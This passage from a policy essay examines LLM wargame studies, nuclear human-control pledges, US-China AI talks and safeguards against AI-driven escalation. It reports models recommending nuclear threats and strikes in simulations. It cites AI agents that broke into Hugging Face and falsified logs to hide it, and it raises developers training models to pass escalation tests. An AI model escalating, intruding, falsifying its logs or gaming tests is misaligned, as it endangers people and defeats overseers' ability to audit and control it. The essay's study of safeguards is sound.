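A fifth change, a 50-word summary of research on escalation, reduced the average by only 8 per cent. The instruction to think about de-escalation worked best, cutting violent acts by more than 80 per cent and nuclear acts from about six across the ten simulations to none. The nations still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but their average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

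Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises the probability of each possible token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that a whole decision is one token, with a 60 per cent chance of a protest and a 40 per cent chance of an air strike. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 0.36 to 0.16, so the chance of a protest rises to 69 per cent. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always chooses the protest.

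If the air strike starts with a 60 per cent probability, however, the same setting makes the model choose it almost every time. A low temperature removes rare extreme choices, but it also makes the model give its most likely answer more consistently, even when that answer is bad. In Elbaum and Panter's game it reduced escalation, presumably because Mistral's most likely moves were fairly mild. Someone would have to check the effect for every new model and kind of crisis.

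Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can control the models' tendency to escalate. Their results show this only for one small model in one invented world. They didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their goals, so some of the reduction in escalation may have come from players doing less overall. They also didn't test the changes on a model such as GPT-5.2, which launched in nearly every run of Touchent's game.

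The same control can also make a model more escalatory. Elbaum and Panter don't think all escalation is bad, and want models to give users what they need in the circumstances. A minister who has already decided to be tough could use it to get tougher advice, and the model would then be no check on her judgement.

### Can AI players teach us about human war?

Payne thinks simulations with AI players can be a powerful tool for studying strategy if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Panda and Reddie think this misunderstands the purpose of a wargame, which is to study how people judge a situation under pressure. They call it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for the best move. A game without people has no careers, loyalties or professional habits to examine.

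League and Dawson agree that researchers can learn much more about models than about people from such games. But they dispute the definition of a wargame, asking whether a game would stop being one if Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, joined it. They expect teams of people and AI systems to make more strategic decisions in future, so they would define wargames as a way to study decision-makers of any kind. On that view, researchers can learn something useful about a real war from an AI player if a government is going to consult the same AI.

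Calibration is the hardest part of using models as substitutes for people. There has been no nuclear war between states to compare a model's decisions with. Older wars provide data, but the models' training data includes how they ended. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. They propose starting with an accurate historical scenario and gradually changing it to find the point at which a model stops repeating history.

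Comparisons with human players are more promising, but they can go out of date quickly. In the Taiwan Strait game, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than its two successors did. AI games can still suggest ideas to test on people. For example, Payne's models never told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident. A human game could check whether officials make the same mistake, though the AI games can't show how often people would make it.

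### What follows for officials who consult a model

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An LLM could still draft the options a minister reads, and those options could depend on the choice of model, the wording of the objective and random variation between runs.

Allies who consult the same model in different languages could get different advice about the same crisis. If the model behaves as Sonnet did, American officers using it in English may read that a strike is the strongest move, while Japanese officers using it in Japanese read that a strike is indefensible. Each group might attribute the difference to the other's politics.

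The benchmark's researchers are more concerned about threats than about recommendations to launch. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat. The researchers warn that planning tools could help make such threats seem normal if they keep suggesting them to officials. A threat can still escalate a crisis, even though it may look moderate beside a nuclear strike.

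League and Dawson also see an intelligence advantage. A government that knew which model its rival used could run the same crisis through it to learn what advice the rival was likely to get. Because the model's answers change from run to run, this would give a range of likely advice, not a firm prediction. The government would also have to guess the rival's prompt and stated objective, and the rival's leaders might still ignore the advice.

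## Safeguards and what each would prevent

A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch would stop a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but it wouldn't stop a minister from ordering an attack because her software has labelled a rescue drone hostile. Governments have agreed mainly on rules like this, although most of the failures in the river crisis happen before anyone gives an order, in the information leaders see, the options they are given and the time they have left to question them.

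### Promises of human control

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The promises differ in what they cover. The other two states are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge its arsenal, and North Korea.

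| State | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France (2022) | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia (2026) | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |
| India (2026) | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
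| Pakistan (in a submission to the UN) | Support for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care in developing military AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. Even that took years of unofficial talks, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general quoted in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

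Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, both have nuclear weapons. One AI program combines satellite and radar data into a warning that Red is preparing its missiles, and another drafts four responses, all of them strikes. Blue's leader reads the warning, thinks for six minutes and orders one of the strikes. She has kept to the US-China promise of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if the warning was false and the list left out the option of waiting.

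The American, British and French promise goes further because it includes "informing" the decision. But those governments haven't said what a person must do at that stage, so an officer who forwards an AI summary without checking it could arguably count as involved. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight. The Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to carry out or enforce the principle.

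AI is already used at this earlier stage. The head of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it to interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026) quotes this statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* and warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of attack options devised by algorithms. He wants states to keep early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and to ban AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets. The disconnection would prevent a software fault from becoming a launch order, but a person could still act on a false warning.

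### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

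Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. By late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

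Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, it leaves a large gap because it covers only "major" operations. An exchange of fire between a drone and a battery probably wouldn't count, but it could start a war.

The incident channel addresses accidental escalation. If Blue's battery fired because of a fault, Blue could use the channel to tell Red before Red's leaders chose a response. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect it to cover other events, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention one.

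In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests addressing military accidents with an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. The proposed agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. But communication helps only if the other side believes what it hears, and in the Proud Prophet wargame neither side believed the other.

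### American and British rules

The US has little law on AI and nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A person must therefore act for a launch to go ahead, which seems to rule out a system that fires unless someone stops it. The provision covers carrying out a decision, but not the advice behind it. In May 2026 the Trump administration went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but a later administration can change that policy without Congress.

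The standard for conventional weapons is looser. SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States affirms "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" for conventional force. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides in the morning that a battery may fire automatically at incoming rockets has used her judgement, even though nobody approves each shot.

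Congress may add to these rules. In June 2026 the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). That month Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on the secure and accountable use of AI by the Pentagon.

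Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This wording clearly puts political leaders in charge, but leaves the armed forces free to use AI almost anywhere below the prime minister. No published test shows how any of these rules would affect a decision in a crisis.

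### Changing what the minister sees

Other safeguards would change the software and the procedures for using it. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says that a leader who receives an AI assessment must, at a minimum, know that AI produced it, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

Showing uncertainty addresses the false confidence that the red symbol can create. Blue's alert could show the chance of shooting down a harmless aircraft next to the chance of destroying a hostile one. The display experiments suggest keeping such additions simple, but they provide no evidence about escalation.

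Always listing restraint as an option would prevent commanders from seeing a menu made up only of attacks. The entry needs as much detail as the others, for example "hold fire for ten minutes, ask the coastguard about the search, and accept a one in five chance of losing the battery". A bare "do nothing" at the bottom of the screen would be easy to skip. Researchers haven't tested whether listing restraint changes what commanders choose. It doesn't guarantee that an LLM will recommend restraint, since every escalation question in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark included "no escalation" and the models still sometimes recommended nuclear threats. An instruction to think about de-escalation worked well in a simulation with one small model, and staff could add it with almost no effort.

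A second assessment is meant to catch a mistaken identification. Suppose Blue's software wrongly calls one harmless aircraft in ten hostile, and a second system has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1 harmless aircraft in 100. But if the second system uses the same film and so repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong about 5.5 in 100 (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). Most of the benefit depends on separate sensors and software, which cost more than a second opinion from the same model.

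Requiring agreement also means missing more real attackers. If each system recognises 90 per cent of them, two independent systems will both recognise only 81 per cent. It would be safer for a disagreement to trigger an urgent human check than to cancel the alarm.

In the USS Vincennes disaster, a correct second assessment existed but never reached the ship's captain. Blue's procedure would have to require the second assessor to report before seeing the first result. Horowitz fears that if armed forces trust AI early warning completely, they might instead cut the number of watch officers, and then there would be no one like Stanislav Petrov to question a false alarm.

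Logs cannot prevent the first mistake, but checking them quickly could keep an error like the false account of the Iranian airliner's path out of the next decision. A useful log would record the sensor data, the confidence figure, the options the software discarded and when the minister saw each screen.

The software must not be able to edit the log of its own activity. VOA, citing Reuters, says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they did by falsifying logs.

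### What delay costs when the attack is real

A deliberate delay gives people time to discover a false alarm, but it also gives a real attacker time. Suppose a ten-minute pause exposes 80 per cent of false alarms, and a mistaken strike by Blue would cost 60 points on some scale of harm. If the attack is real, the pause costs Blue an extra 20 points because it loses the battery. With a probability p that the attack is real, the pause is worthwhile when:

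(1 − p) × 0.8 × 60 > p × 20

This is true whenever p is below about 71 per cent. If Blue would instead lose 150 points by pausing, because Red could also destroy Blue's headquarters, the limit falls to about 24 per cent.

The length of the delay should therefore depend on the action. Shooting down a rocket on its way to a barracks can't wait ten minutes, and needlessly intercepting a rocket harms few people. A strike on launchers inside Red's territory does far more damage if the alarm is false, and Blue can often delay it. The Defense Science Board made a similar distinction between heavy and light missile attacks after the Patriot shootdowns.

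The risk of delaying nuclear retaliation depends mostly on whether a state's forces would survive a first strike. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders time to check a warning. A state with vulnerable missiles would find this hard to accept unless it first made them safer from attack, for instance by moving them to submarines.

An opponent could also exploit a delay. If Red knows that Blue always waits ten minutes, it can plan an attack that finishes sooner. Blue could keep the length of the delay secret, or spread out its forces so that a ten-minute attack can't destroy them all.

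The best evidence for pauses is the brief trading halt during the 2010 stock-market crash. That halt stopped every trader at once, whereas a pause by Blue would leave its opponent free to act.

### An escalation test before deployment

A pre-deployment test would check whether a tool recommends force too readily. It should cover the whole tool as officers will use it, including the prompt, the temperature setting and the screen, because a model that refuses a request in ordinary conversation may not refuse it in the tool.

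The testers would run several models through the same crises so that a commander could compare the model being offered with the alternatives. They would reword each situation, change the countries' names and the stated objective, and repeat it in every language that allied staffs use. The crises should also run for many turns, because some models choose more harmful targets late in a war.

Testers need many runs to find rare failures. If a tool recommends an unprovoked attack once in 1,000 runs, ten runs have a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 3,000 runs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testers should decide beforehand how many such results would block deployment, and should count threats as well as attacks. They should also keep some scenarios secret, or developers could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer in other crises.

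Games that compare teams of officers with and without the tool would take months, far longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models allows. A workable compromise might be to repeat the automated runs for every update and the human games once a year, or sooner if the automated results change sharply.

It is an open question who should run the escalation test. The company that sells a tool has the best access to it but also the strongest reason to want it to pass. Outside researchers are more independent, but they would need security clearances to see the real prompts and data. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, whose tasks include policy on evaluating AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The committee could make an escalation test compulsory.

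Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* proposes that Congress fund a joint crisis simulation centre in the office of the secretary of war, with formal measures of how well wargames prepare leaders for AI-enabled war. Such a centre could run both halves of the test, but it would have to work very differently from the Pentagon's current wargames, which the group describes as hard to repeat and poorly documented.

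Passing a test would show only that a tool behaved acceptably in the crises the testers thought of. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspecting a neural network's internals can't yet show conclusively how it will behave, so testers have to rely on watching what it does.

### Does restraint help the other side?

The usual objection is that a state that slows down gives an advantage to an enemy that doesn't. This fear is a major obstacle to international agreements, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In February 2026 a summit in La Coruña, Spain, offered states a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments and robust testing of military AI. Kimball says the summit series that produced it lacks American, Russian and Chinese support. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI in order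 to act faster than their opponents.

The objection is strongest against a state that gives up AI altogether. In the earlier example, if Red used AI and Blue didn't, Blue's minister had no time to decide. If Blue adopts AI, she has 9 minutes, and spending 4 of them on a second assessment still leaves her 5. The check makes her worse off only if the first assessment was right.

Several of the other measures add almost no delay in a crisis. Testing happens beforehand, logging runs in the background, and a better alert takes no longer to read than a misleading one. Horowitz adds that armed forces want their systems to work and that leaders dislike losing control over escalation. These are selfish reasons for caution that apply whatever the enemy does, but they may not be enough for a government that fears a first strike.

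Bessent replies that a shared rule has "nothing to do with competition" because both sides accept it. That works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent. Red can use satellites to count Blue's launchers, but not to check whether Blue's officers read the second assessment.
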